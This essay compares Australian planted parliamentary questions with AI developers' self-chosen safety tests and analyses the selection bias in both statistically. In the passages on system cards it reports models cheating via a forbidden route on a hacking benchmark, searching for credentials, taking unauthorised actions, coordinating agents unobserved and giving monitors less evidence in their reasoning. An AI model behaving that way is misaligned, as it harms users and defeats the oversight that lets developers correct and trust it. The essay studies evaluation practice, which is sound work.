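# Planted parliamentary questions and developer-chosen AI safety tests

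## Planted questions in parliament and developers' own safety tests

In Australian politics, a Dorothy Dixer (often shortened to "Dixer") is a question that a government minister arranges for a backbencher from their own party to ask in parliament, so that the minister can make prepared points in reply. A backbencher is a member who holds no ministerial post. The practice is routine in both houses of the federal parliament, and few people try to hide it.

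Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also answer questions of their own choosing. Before a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new language model (a program that produces text, and increasingly takes actions on a computer, in response to instructions), its staff run many tests on the model and publish results as evidence about its safety. The same staff choose most of the test questions, the test conditions and the results that outsiders get to read. This resembles a planted parliamentary question, but the comparison is easy to overstate. It is an analogy rather than an established idea in the study of AI testing, and how far it holds depends on the details of each practice.

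### Question time

Question time is the part of a parliamentary sitting in which ministers answer members' oral questions. In Australia's federal lower house, the House of Representatives, it begins at 2 pm, when the Speaker, who presides, asks whether there are any questions. Several members may stand, but the Speaker always gives the first "call", or permission to ask, to an opposition member, often the Leader of the Opposition, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 1*. By convention, the call then alternates between government and non-government members. Members outside both the government and the opposition get priority on the fifth, thirteenth and twenty-first questions of the day, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Who decides who gets to ask questions during question time?*

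Alternation settles which side asks next, but not who on that side asks or what they ask. In *Accountability or Inability*, McGowan (2008) compared question time in four parliaments under the rules of 2006 and found no standing order on the choice of questioner. The Speaker works from lists supplied by the whips, the party officials who organise their own party's members. The government therefore controls its half of the questions before the sitting starts.

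Australian members ask their questions "without notice", so a minister does not see the text beforehand, whereas members of the British House of Commons table most of their opening questions three days ahead. The Parliament of Australia's *Question Time*, a chapter of the House of Representatives' official handbook, describes ministers checking press and television to guess likely subjects. A minister already knows the content of a Dixer, or planted question, so the lack of notice hides only the other side's questions.

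The rules on answers are looser than the rules on questions. The standing orders that McGowan examined had two detailed provisions on the form and content of questions, but required only that answers be relevant. Speakers tended not to enforce even that requirement strictly. According to the House's own handbook, "the interpretation given to 'relevant' has at times been very wide". Nobody can oblige a minister to answer. Dissatisfied members usually could not press the point either, because most Speakers had declined to allow supplementary questions, the immediate follow-ups that were standard in the British, Canadian and New Zealand chambers.

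*The life and (possible) death of Dorothy Dix* (Evans, 2020) recounts an exchange from June 2020. The opposition leader, Anthony Albanese, asked how many Australians had no job because the prime minister had excluded them from JobKeeper, the pandemic wage subsidy. The prime minister, Scott Morrison, replied that the government's responses had put no one out of work, and criticised Albanese for asking. An opposition member objected that this was not relevant, but the Speaker quickly dismissed the objection. Morrison then turned to a corruption scandal in the Victorian branch of Albanese's party. The Speaker intervened over the imputation against Albanese, which Morrison had to withdraw, but the question about JobKeeper stayed unanswered.

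### How a Dorothy Dixer works

Ministers can easily evade hostile questions, but they still arrange friendly ones because evasion looks bad and friendly questions don't require it. A footnote in the Parliament of Australia's *House of Representatives Practice* defines these planted questions, called Dorothy Dixers, as "Questions which Ministers have arranged for government Members to ask".

Suppose a housing minister wants to announce that a building scheme is ahead of schedule. The minister's office drafts a question and answer about the scheme and gives the question to a backbencher, whose name the whip puts on the day's list. When the government side's turn comes, the backbencher reads out the question. Evans describes a formula for such questions, which open with "Will the minister update the House" and close with something like "and are there any other approaches?" Another common ending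 asks whether the minister is aware of any alternative policies. The minister then delivers the prepared answer, starting with the good news about the scheme and then criticising the opposition's housing policy.

The closing tag matters because, when relevance to the question is the only test of an answer, whoever drafts the question also decides what the answer may cover. If the backbencher had asked only about the building scheme, an attack on the opposition would have been open to objection, however weak the enforcement, but asking about alternatives makes the attack part of the answer.

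The name refers to Dorothy Dix, an American advice columnist who reputedly made up some of her readers' questions so she could print more interesting answers. Australian retellings report this only as her reputation, and Evans writes only that people suspected her of it. Australian politicians have used the term since the 1950s. Hardly anyone knows the term in other countries where her column was just as popular.

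Planted questions give the government publicity, since most Australians see parliament through clips of question time on the evening news, and a prepared answer can supply the clip. They also give the minister an opening to attack opponents and let the backbencher speak on the record about a subject that may matter to local voters. Answering them also uses up time in which opponents could ask hostile questions.

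A government backbencher could in principle ask a friendly question that the minister had not arranged and did not expect. Such a question would not be a Dixer, but it is rare. Opposition members also choose their questions, usually to embarrass the government, but unlike a minister who arranges a Dixer, they do not also write the answers.

McGowan accepts that answers to government questions are "invariably scripted" and dwell on whatever flatters the government, but still counts them as a mild form of accountability because they put information before parliament. Malcolm Mackellar, a retired public servant, called the Dixer "an absurdity based on a fiction", the fiction being that the backbencher thought of the question. Evans quotes the remark from Mackellar's submission to the parliamentary inquiry that produced the Standing Committee on Procedure's *A window on the House* (2021). The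 two views are more compatible than they sound. Everything in the housing minister's answer may be true, and some of it may be news, but a plain ministerial statement would have conveyed it just as well without suggesting that anyone had tested the minister.

### How a developer tests a model before release

The nearest thing to Hansard, the official transcript of parliament, in the world of AI development is the system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks, usually at release. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems are developed, evaluated and deployed. The resemblance to Hansard is loose, because parliamentary staff compile Hansard and print what everyone said, while the developer writes the system card. OpenAI's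 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the model of that name, is a good specimen: long, fairly candid, and explicit about many of the choices behind it. (The company has since put out OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for a newer model.)

OpenAI chose the subjects of Astra's tests, which included harmful requests, the protection of users under 18, health advice, factual errors and "jailbreaks", which are messages written to get round a model's training to refuse. Much of the card concerns alignment, roughly whether the model stays within what its users and developer have authorised. OpenAI retired two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored near the top on them. During internal use, its staff had noticed that separate AI agents working for the same user communicated with one another, and OpenAI acknowledged that none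 of its published measurements captured this.

A prompt is the input that a tester gives the model, which can be a question, a conversation so far, or a task with files and tools. The analogy with a Dixer is weaker here, because a minister's office drafts questions that the minister can answer comfortably, while OpenAI often chose prompts that its models were likely to find difficult. It built its main set of harmful requests from real conversations that earlier models had handled poorly, and took test cases for factual accuracy from chats in which users had complained of an error. For one alignment test, it picked the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and added a second, forbidden route to the answer to see whether the model would cheat when honest attempts failed. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model used for comparison throughout, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden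 route in 55.4% of runs at the highest effort setting, while Astra never did.

Even hard questions can favour the new model, depending on how they were chosen. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts came from an attacking program instructed to defeat the company's earlier models. As OpenAI points out, those models should therefore be expected to do badly on the prompts, so some of the new model's lead comes from the selection. Another test avoids this problem by using ordinary work. The company took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last step, and had both models generate that step again. Nobody picked the tasks for their difficulty, but they all came from OpenAI's employees, and the company warns that outside use may differ.

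The same prompt can produce quite different behaviour depending on what testers call the elicitation setup, which consists of the instructions that accompany the prompt, the tools available, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on, and any extra training the model gets before the test. OpenAI ran most of its tests without the outer layer of safeguards that protects the released product, to measure the model by itself. In one set of simulated office tasks, it deliberately varied the setup. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a harmful or unauthorised outcome in 18.8% of cases without a written policy on when to stop and ask for the user's approval, and in 8.0% with the policy, which users get by default. For Astra, the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. Sol, the older model, therefore has no single rate of harm in these tasks, and a reader who saw only one of its figures would get a different impression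 depending on which one it was.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the same choice applied to a whole product. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards, strict for the general public and looser for vetted customers. Anthropic decided case by case which version to test, and stated its choice each time.

A grader then marks the answers. The grader can be a person, a fixed rule or, very often now, another AI model with a written description of what counts as a failure. In the Codex test, an automated monitor rated the severity of each response from 0 to 4. OpenAI defined level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting stored data without asking. By that standard, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Both counts depend on OpenAI's definition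 and on how accurately the monitor applied it.

In some evaluations, AI models produce nearly the whole conversation. *Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the spring 2026 version of Anthropic's broadest alignment test. People wrote about 1,150 scenarios, and an investigator model played them out against the model under test, inventing users and tool results and sometimes rewinding to try again. A separate judge model scored the outcome on some 30 dimensions. Because Anthropic's staff wrote the scenarios but not each question, they were further removed from the exchange than a minister's office is from a Dixer.

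A grader can examine a model's internals as well as what it writes. As a language model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A probe is a classifier trained on those activations to detect a property such as deception. To build a deception probe, researchers collect examples in which they know whether the model was being deceptive, fit a simple statistical rule that separates the activations in the deceptive examples from those in the others, and apply the rule to new cases. The researchers choose the examples, the part of the network to read and the score at which the probe raises an alarm. Other methods of reading a model's internals involve similar decisions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a procedure from a later Anthropic card in which an investigator with tools for inspecting the model's internals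 reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or higher.

Last, the developer decides what to publish. OpenAI described four of Astra's level 3 cases and gave only a count of the others. Within three weeks of release, it had also withdrawn a comparison chart it thought confusing and corrected a set of health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test. Both changes appear in a public log. The card also contains many unfavourable findings, which a minister would not plant a question to reveal. OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, that Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a British government institute had got the model to attack simulated software suppliers. Outside testers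 like the institute work on a minority of the evaluations, and Anthropic states that it ran most of its own in-house.

A minister's answer to a planted question is prepared before the backbencher asks it, whereas a developer's staff do not write the model's replies and can be unpleasantly surprised by them. In both practices, though, the side being questioned has a large say in the questions. This can produce a selection effect, in which the answers to the chosen questions differ from the answers to all the questions that someone could have asked. This can happen even if every figure the developer reports is correct and nobody at the company meant to mislead. It is therefore unclear whether a developer's tests show how the system behaves or only what the developer set it up to display.

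## What planted questions do to the parliamentary record

Selection effects are easier to measure in parliament than in most institutions. Ministers answer friendly and hostile questions in the same hour and under the same rules, and Hansard prints all the replies. A reader can compare the replies to each kind and work out how much friendly questions improve the average reply.

McGowan studied three days of question time from 2006 (11 May, 20 June and 18 October, or 19 October in New Zealand) in the Australian and New Zealand Houses of Representatives and the British and Canadian Houses of Commons. He rated each of 561 questions as answered, partly answered or not answered. He took more answers to mean more accountability, since he holds that even a scripted answer delivers some.

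In the Australian House, government backbenchers asked 29 questions over the three days, and ministers answered all 29. The opposition and the independents also asked 29. Ministers answered 5 of those, partly answered 8 and did not answer 16.

Ministers answered, at least in part, 42 of the 58 questions from the two sides combined, or 72%. (McGowan, adding rounded averages, gets 73%.) Without the government's questions, they answered 13 of 29, or 45%. Both percentages are correct, but only the lower one measures how often ministers answer questions from outside the government.

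McGowan did not establish which of the 29 government questions a minister had arranged, so government questions are used here as a proxy for Dorothy Dixers. The proxy is probably close. In *An analysis of effectiveness of parliamentary questions in the Queensland Parliament*, Ojha and Mishra (2010) classified the oral questions asked there between 1996 and 1998. They classified 91% of government members' questions as Dixers under one government and 93% under the next, which came from the opposing side of politics.

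### How the mix of questions moves the average

The pooled figure is a weighted average. Let *s* be the share of questions that come from the government side, *f* the proportion of these friendly questions that ministers answer at least in part, and *h* the same proportion for everyone else's questions. Then:

overall rate = *s* × *f* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

In McGowan's Australian sample, *f* is 1 and *h* is 13/29, or about 0.45. With *s* at one half, the formula gives the 72% above. If ministers kept treating each side the same way and only the mix changed, the overall rate would be 45% with no friendly questions, 59% with a quarter, and 86% with three quarters. If 92% of questions were friendly, Australian ministers would match British ministers' 96%, the best rate in the study, while still ignoring more than half of the opposition's questions.

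The mix differs so much between parliaments that the pooled rates are a poor guide to how ministers behave. The table below adds up McGowan's daily counts for the three days.

| Chamber | Questions | From the government side | At least partly answered: all | At least partly answered: non-government | Fully answered: all | Fully answered: non-government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 58 | 50% | 72% | 45% | 59% | 17% |
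| New Zealand | 218 | 17% | 81% | 77% | 51% | 42% |
| Britain | 163 | 51% | 96% | 91% | 66% | 46% |
| Canada | 122 | 7% | 78% | 76% | 48% | 43% |

The mix of friendly and other questions changes how the countries rank on full answers. Australian ministers fully answered 59% of questions overall, a higher rate than in New Zealand or Canada. But ministers in all three countries fully answered every friendly question, and the Australians fully answered far fewer of the others. Australia comes out ahead only because half of its questions were friendly. This is closely related to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison between two groups reverses when their subgroups are merged.

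McGowan ranked the chambers by the number of answers a day. Australia came last with 14, behind Canada with 31, Britain with 52 and New Zealand with 58. Without the government's questions, Australia falls to about 4, Canada to 29, Britain to 24 and New Zealand to 47, so Canada overtakes Britain and Australia stays last.

The British figures complicate the idea that friendly questions cause evasion. Government members asked 83 of the 163 questions, yet ministers gave at least a partial answer to 73 of the other 80. McGowan credits two British arrangements. The Speaker leaves their party on taking the chair, and each minister faces questions on only one or two days a month. British ministers also get notice of most opening questions. Four chambers are too few to separate these explanations. The British chamber was the only one where government members got any partial answers, and they got 12.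 Perhaps fewer of their questions were scripted, since a computerised shuffle decides the order of the opening questions, but McGowan did not test this.

### How far to trust the ratings

McGowan made all 561 judgments himself, and he concedes that deciding whether a minister has answered is always partly subjective. He asked five other people to rate eight of the replies, two chosen at random from each chamber, and their ratings matched his in 28 of 40 cases. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a reply was a full or partial answer. The raters agreed with him 39 times out of 40 on whether the minister had answered at all. The "at least partly answered" columns are therefore more reliable than the "fully answered" ones, and the reversal in the ranking is less certain than the gap between 72% and 45%.

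However, McGowan had rated only one of the eight replies as not answered, and it came from New Zealand. Nobody else checked any of the 16 Australian replies that produce the low rate.

The sample is also small. A standard 95% confidence interval around 13 out of 29 runs from about 28% to 62%. Even the top of that range is well below the rates for non-government questions in the other three chambers, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Australia's lower rate. But the calculation assumes the questions are independent, and an opposition often spends much of a sitting on one subject. Ministers at least partly answered 3 of the 10 non-government questions on 11 May, and 5 of 10 and 5 of 9 on the other two days.

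### Hostile questions and evasive replies

The two sides of the House also ask different kinds of questions, so who is asking may not fully explain the gap between 100% and 45%. In *Can the Opposition Effectively Ensure Government Accountability in Question Time?*, Rasiah (2010) examined the House's exchanges about Iraq in February and March 2003, around the start of the American-led invasion. She found almost all the replies to opposition questions evasive. She also held the opposition partly responsible, because its questions were often hostile, rhetorical or impossible to answer in a single reply.

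Government members nearly always asked one thing at a time, while most opposition members asked two or more. Her main example is a turn by the opposition leader, Simon Crean, on 6 February. Crean began by mocking the Treasurer for his long silence on Iraq, although the standing orders forbid argument in a question. He then asked the minister representing the defence minister five things:

- whether 40 or more Australian personnel were at the Australian headquarters in the Gulf;
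- whether they had been there since October;
- whether they now shared a location with the American command;
- whether their job was to liaise on plans for war;
- whether those plans already included Australian troops.

Several of the five parts began with phrases like "Isn't it true". Rasiah points out that such phrases assert a view more than they request information, and tend to invite a rebuttal. Even a willing minister would have struggled to remember all five parts, and under McGowan's scheme an honest attempt might have counted only as "partly answered".

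Ministers also evaded the few direct questions that the opposition asked, so bad questions only partly explain the evasion. On the same day, Crean asked the prime minister, John Howard, whether he would tell President Bush that Australia would not go to war without the authority of the United Nations. Rasiah counted three relevant sentences in Howard's long reply, which said that the government had not yet decided and that parliament would debate any decision. Most of the rest attacked the opposition. When opposition members interjected, the Speaker, who belonged to Howard's party, rebuked them and let him continue. Rasiah works through examples like these without giving a rate of evasion, so her results cannot confirm McGowan's 45%, but they are consistent with it. So is another of her papers on the Iraq questions, published by the Parliament of Australia, in which she found that ministers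 avoided proper answers unless the question came from their own side.

RNZ's *Question Time, not Answer Time* (2025) describes New Zealand ministers as well prepared for "patsy" questions, the local name for friendly ones, and much less forthcoming with the opposition. In one week in October 2025, the opposition leader, Chris Hipkins, asked simpler questions about one thing at a time. This didn't get him more answers, but it made the prime minister's dodging easier to see. However, that was only one week, and at least one of the simpler questions still included a complaint about the price of bread.

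Ministers would probably answer a neutral person more often than the 45% rate for opposition questions, because the opposition picks questions that will embarrass the government. In *Claim Labor is answering fewer questions misleads* (Wark, 2024), political scientist Diana Perche said that questions from the crossbench (members outside both the government and the main opposition) were more likely to be real requests for information. She said ministers often took them more seriously and gave more informative replies.

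Written questions in Queensland fit this too. Ojha and Mishra scored the replies to 3,604 of them and judged about 70% effective, meaning that the minister supplied the information, took action or promised to. The rate was between 70% and 80% for the opposition, the independents and the government's own members. Written questions attract less publicity and give the minister time to look things up, and under those conditions the advantage of government members largely disappeared. However, government members asked only 28 of the questions, so their rate is a rough estimate, and it is generous to count a promise of action as effective.

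### Who asks the questions now

McGowan's figures are 20 years old, but government members still ask about half the questions. Wark reports official figures showing an average of 20.2 questions a sitting in the parliament elected in 2022, up to August 2024. Government members asked an average of 10.12, the opposition 7.19 and the crossbench 2.9. In the previous parliament, the government averaged 9.95, the opposition 9.68 and the crossbench 1.06.

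The crossbench's share of non-government questions therefore rose from about 10% to 29%. If Perche is right about how ministers treat crossbenchers, the overall answer rate should have gone up even if ministers behaved towards each group as before. Someone repeating McGowan's study today would need to separate three groups of questioners instead of two.

The total has barely moved since. The Department of the House of Representatives' *Work of the Session* (2026) gives 584 oral questions for the spring sittings of 2025, or 20.1 per question time. The opposition's average was 9.1 in the parliament that McGowan studied, but it had dropped to 6.7 according to Hawke (2026), in *Labor Vote Against More Question Time Transparency*, a press release from the opposition's manager of business in the House. Hawke presents the decline as the government avoiding scrutiny. His numbers come from the House's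 Procedure Office but leave out the crossbench, and Wark judged a similar complaint misleading in 2024 for that reason.

None of these counts includes a judgment of the replies. In *Looking through the 'Window on the House'*, Hebden and Perche (2023) assessed the quality of question time from 1991 to 2020 and found that it varied a great deal but had not declined. Nothing in their conclusion suggests that ministers were unusually evasive in 2006. But if quality varies that much, three days are weak evidence for an exact rate.

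### Whether Dixers inform parliament

McGowan defends Dixers by suggesting that a scripted answer may even contain better information than the vague and irrelevant replies the opposition often gets. He quotes an earlier paper by Rasiah, who argued that Dixers immediately halve question time's potential for accountability. McGowan responds that ministers answer opposition questions so rarely that more of them would not necessarily help.

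His own data can show that the two disagree about whether an answer that the minister arranged to give should count, though they could still agree about how ministers behave. Suppose the opposition had asked the government's 29 questions as well as its own, and ministers had answered at the same 45% rate. Ministers would have answered 26 questions at least in part instead of 42, which supports McGowan. But the number of such answers to people outside the government would have doubled, from 13 to 26, as Rasiah's "half" implies.

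If anything, half is too low, because ministers talk for longer when the question is friendly. In the parliament of 2004 to 2007, their answers averaged 2 minutes 48 seconds to government questions and 1 minute 19 seconds to opposition ones. If each side asks the same number of questions, friendly ones take up about 68% of the answering time. Answering ten Dixers takes 28 minutes. Ignoring the time spent asking questions, that is enough for about 21 replies of average length to the opposition, though ministers might give longer replies if they had that time. McGowan accepts the point about time and calls length the one major problem with Dixers.

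He also observes that Australian ministers gave by far the longest answers of the four chambers and were the least likely to answer the question, and concludes that longer answers are not necessarily better. But the longest Australian answers went to government members, whose questions ministers always answered, and the evasive replies were mostly short.

Canada offers some evidence against McGowan's pessimism. Nearly all the questions there came from outside the government, and ministers answered 76% of those at least in part. So a question time dominated by the opposition can produce answers, though nobody knows whether Australian ministers would behave like Canadian ones if they lost their Dixers.

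How much parliament learns from a Dixer depends on the question. Ojha and Mishra describe one that let Queensland's health minister explain how the government had cut waiting times for elective surgery. The answer was flattering, but it gave parliament information about the minister's own work. Other government members asked the education minister about the opposition's policy on commercial activities in schools, and the health minister about the previous government's financial mismanagement. Answers to those questions could hardly help anyone hold the current government to account.

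A minister can turn an answer on even a respectable subject into an attack on the opposition. In February 2003, the foreign minister, Alexander Downer, answered a planted question about Saddam Hussein's treatment of Iraqi women. Rasiah shows that he moved from there to Iraq's weapons, and then contrasted his own side's concern with the "constant chatter" of the members opposite. By then the Speaker had warned an opposition member for interrupting.

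Some of the information is not new, either. In 2018, a Queensland member, S. Andrew, complained that Dixers just let the government repeat its media releases, and asked the premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, to support a review. In her written reply (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 1224*, 2018), she defended the equal division of questions between the two sides as a long-standing convention.

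Few members of the public who have given an opinion share McGowan's tolerance. In 2020, during the federal inquiry into question time, the magazine Inside Story reported that nearly every submission so far had called for an end to Dixers. The inquiry's chair told the Australian Parliament that more than 95% of the almost 3,500 people who answered its survey wanted some change to question time. Those people volunteered, however, and viewers who were content with question time had little reason to respond.

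McGowan is probably right that some Dixers inform parliament. That is a reason to read the answers, but not to count them in a rate meant to show how ministers respond to scrutiny. Ojha and Mishra faced this problem when they designed their study, because ministers always answered Dixers fully, as part of the government's publicity. Including them would have made the government look more answerable than it was, so Ojha and Mishra analysed the oral questions separately and calculated their success rate from the written ones, where they had found no Dixers.

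## What an answer to a chosen question can prove

McGowan could measure how much friendly questions raise ministers' answer rate because Hansard also prints the replies to everyone else. Readers of a system card can rarely make such a comparison because they usually see only results from the tests the developer chose.

The case against relying on such answers has four premises:

1. The side being tested chose the questions.
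2. It could predict the answers.
3. The questions it left out would have gone differently.
4. The audience takes the answers as typical.

Therefore the answers mislead the audience about typical behaviour.

Published answers mislead if the omitted questions would have gone differently and the audience treats the published answers as typical. This is true whoever picked the questions, and even a random draw can mislead through bad luck. Choosing the questions and predicting the answers matter because they make such a difference likely and suggest its direction. A minister's office that can foresee the answers will leave out the embarrassing questions.

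The same difference can arise even if nobody predicts the answers, because the choice of questions only has to be correlated with them. For example, a team that tests a model on the kinds of task it trained the model to do may end up with easy questions.

The premise about the audience is the weakest one for an ordinary Dixer. People who follow Australian politics know what a Dixer is, and few of them would conclude that ministers answer every question so helpfully, though someone who sees only a clip on the evening news might.

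### Harder cases

Suppose a government backbencher asks the housing minister about the building scheme without warning, so the minister neither chose the question nor could have prepared for it. But the backbencher wants the minister to look good, and so asks about the houses already finished and not about the cost. The minister would have done worse on the questions the backbencher left out. The answer is therefore almost as poor a guide to how the minister handles scrutiny as the answer to a Dixer would be. The premise about who chose the question is too narrow, since a friendly chooser can produce the same selection effect.

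Suppose the opposition writes a hostile question and someone leaks it to the minister the night before. The minister's side had no part in choosing the question, but it can prepare. That preparation will probably make the reply better than replies to questions that nobody leaked, so it is a mistake to take it as typical. If every question came with notice, as most opening questions do in Britain, a prepared reply would be typical.

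A developer that publishes its own model's failures, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, satisfies the premise about choice and perhaps the one about prediction. The model may well have done better on the questions the developer left out. If so, a reader who took the published failures as typical would think the model worse than it is, so the argument still applies, but the error counts against the developer. The failures are still good evidence that the model can fail in those ways, because the company had little reason to invent them. They are weaker evidence that the company found nothing worse, since a company can also win trust by admitting small faults.

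### Leading questions, cherry-picking and teaching to the test

The argument is about curated elicitation, in which the side being questioned chooses the questions or conditions used to draw out behaviour. Other practices make evidence unreliable in different ways.

A leading question pushes the respondent towards an answer by its wording. Simon Crean's questions about Iraq, which used the phrase "Isn't it true", were leading questions from an opponent. Cherry-picking happens after the answers are in, when someone who has run many tests publishes only the best results, so it requires no prediction. Teaching to the test changes the respondent. A student who has memorised the answers to a list of questions will do well on them whoever wrote them, and even a random draw from the list will overstate what the student knows.

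A Dixer is both curated and, because of its closing tag, leading. The minister's office can't cherry-pick, though, because Hansard prints every reply.

### Existence, frequency and worst-case claims

A chosen question weakens the evidence for some claims more than for others. The answer might be used to show that a system can do something (an existence claim), how often it does it (a frequency claim), or that it never does it (a worst-case claim).

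One success is enough to prove that a model can do something. If a developer picks a broken program and its model repairs it without hidden help, then the model can repair that program, even if the developer picked it expecting success and the model fails on a thousand others. The same holds for harmful abilities. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that a model is capable of some harmful output with the hypothesis that it is not. If a testing procedure wrongly reports the output with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 1/ε, or a hundredfold when ε is 1%, even if the testers spent weeks looking for it.

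For the same reason, no number of successes can prove a worst-case claim, though one reproduced failure refutes it. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 would answer 2,100 independent questions without a failure 97.9% of the time, and 100,000 questions 36.8% of the time. If people used that model ten million times a day, it would produce about 100 harmful outputs daily.

Repeating a question can matter as much as changing it, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. A prompt that has drawn many safe replies may still draw a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harmful outputs from a "safe" model are often rare but would still occur at the scale of real deployment. Most safety tests focus on dangerous inputs and neglect this variation in the outputs.

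A claim about how often a system does something needs test questions that resemble expected use. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes performance evaluations, which usually concern the average case and so can use a representative sample, from safety evaluations, which have to look for misbehaviour in unusual situations and under attack. A random sample is therefore right for estimating a rate but inefficient for finding the worst case. Testers looking for the worst case should choose the questions most likely to make the system misbehave.

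When the questions are chosen at random, a test with no failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. By a standard approximation called the rule of three, no failures in *n* independent questions gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 questions. Similar questions provide less evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, testers write 25 variants of each template, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. The effective number of questions is then about 29% of the nominal number, so 300 questions provide about as much evidence as 88 independent ones.

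A chosen failure is strong evidence against the claim that a model never fails, but it can be weak evidence about how often it fails. Kaur compares two models on 520 questions, where the safer model has half the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is 1 in 1,000, a single failure favours the worse model by about 1.5 to 1, while no failures favours the safer one by only 1.3 to 1. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the worse model should fail about five times, so a single failure favours the safer model by about 7 to 1, and no failures favours it by about 14 to 1. Readers therefore can't learn anything about frequency from a published failure unless they also know how many questions the testers asked.

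### The size of the bias

For a frequency claim, the bias from choosing questions is a simple difference:

bias = average over the chosen questions − average over expected use

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites this difference in a way that shows where it comes from. List every expected use of a system separately, so that common situations appear many times. Let *G* be 1 for a use in which the system fails and 0 otherwise, and let *R* be 1 for a use that the testers include and 0 otherwise. Then:

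bias = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the share of all uses that the testers include, *σ* is the standard deviation of *G*, and *ρ* is the correlation between *R* and *G*. The average of *G* over the chosen questions equals the average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*, the average of *R*. Subtracting the overall average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. The covariance is *ρ* × *σ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)), and dividing it by *f* gives the formula.

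Random selection keeps *ρ* at zero on average. If testers tend to avoid the uses in which the system fails, *ρ* is negative and the measured failure rate is too low. The middle factor is large when the test covers a small share of all uses, as it nearly always does, so even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. Meng estimated *ρ* at about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large survey of the 2016 American election. With that correlation, 2.3 million responses were about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

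In this example, two models each answer 300 questions in a safety test. Model A fails in 0.1% of all situations. Model B fails in 0.1% of familiar situations and 3.9% of unfamiliar ones. Each kind makes up half of expected use, so Model B's overall failure rate is 2%. The table gives the probability that each model completes the test with no failures.

| Source of the 300 questions | Model A | Model B | Odds favouring A after a clean sheet, from even odds |
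|---|---|---|---|
| All situations, at random | 0.74 | 0.002 | about 320 to 1 |
| Familiar half only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 to 1 |
| Unfamiliar half only | 0.74 | 0.000007 | about 110,000 to 1 |

A perfect score on random questions shows almost conclusively which of the two models the testers had, but the same score on familiar questions gives no information about which it was. Choosing questions can also improve a test, because the unfamiliar half distinguishes the models far better than a random sample does.

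Suppose Model B will have a million uses and shows no failures in the 300 that are tested. The measured failure rate is 2 percentage points too low. With *σ* at 0.14 and the middle factor at about 58, *ρ* is only −0.0025. Nobody could spot a correlation that small by reading the questions.

Asking more familiar questions makes a wrong estimate look more precise. Meng describes the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". With 30,000 familiar questions, Model B would fail about 30 times, and a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07% to 0.14%, but the estimate would still be wrong by a factor of 20.

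The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample, but it assumes that the recorded values are correct. A grader that misses failures adds a separate error. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a study that applied Meng's framework to surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, objects that the correlation leaves out sources of survey error other than biased sampling. The formula is also more useful for explaining a bias than for detecting one, because calculating *ρ* requires knowing how the system behaves in untested uses.

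Ordinary users would never ask many of the test questions, so those questions are not a sample of expected use. The difference between the two averages still exists, but a test with no failures then places no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test to the use. In Kaur's extreme case, all the failures could come from a kind of question that users ask constantly and the test almost never includes.

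### Severe tests

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a general account of why the familiar questions are such poor evidence. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she argues that data support a claim only to the extent that they agree with it and come from a test the claim would probably not have passed so well if it were false. The severity of a test measures how thoroughly it has probed the claim, not how probable the claim is.

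The claim that a model fails in less than 1% of use is true of Model A and false of Model B. On 300 random questions, Model B would fail at least once with probability 99.8%, so those questions are a severe test of the claim. On 300 familiar questions, the probability is 26%, so Model B would usually have no failures. Severity also depends on how strong the claim is. A model that failed in just over 0.1% of use would have no failures on 300 random questions nearly three times in four, so that result is weak evidence that a model fails in less than 0.1% of use.

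A badly chosen comparison can make weak evidence look strong. In an example Mayo discusses, someone sees one white swan and compares the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. The sighting refutes the second hypothesis but gives little reason to prefer 90% to 30% or 60%. Similarly, a test with no failures may show that a new model is safer than a very unsafe old one but rule out few of the new model's possible failure rates.

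Mayo uses the term "biasing selection effects" for choices of data or hypotheses, such as cherry-picking, that undermine a test's severity or make it impossible to assess. Suppose a developer gives Model B five batches of 50 random questions and publishes only the best batch. Each batch has a 36% chance of being clean, so the chance that at least one of the five is clean is about 90%. A clean batch would favour Model A by 2.6 to 1 if it were the only one run, but by only 1.1 to 1 if it were the best of five.

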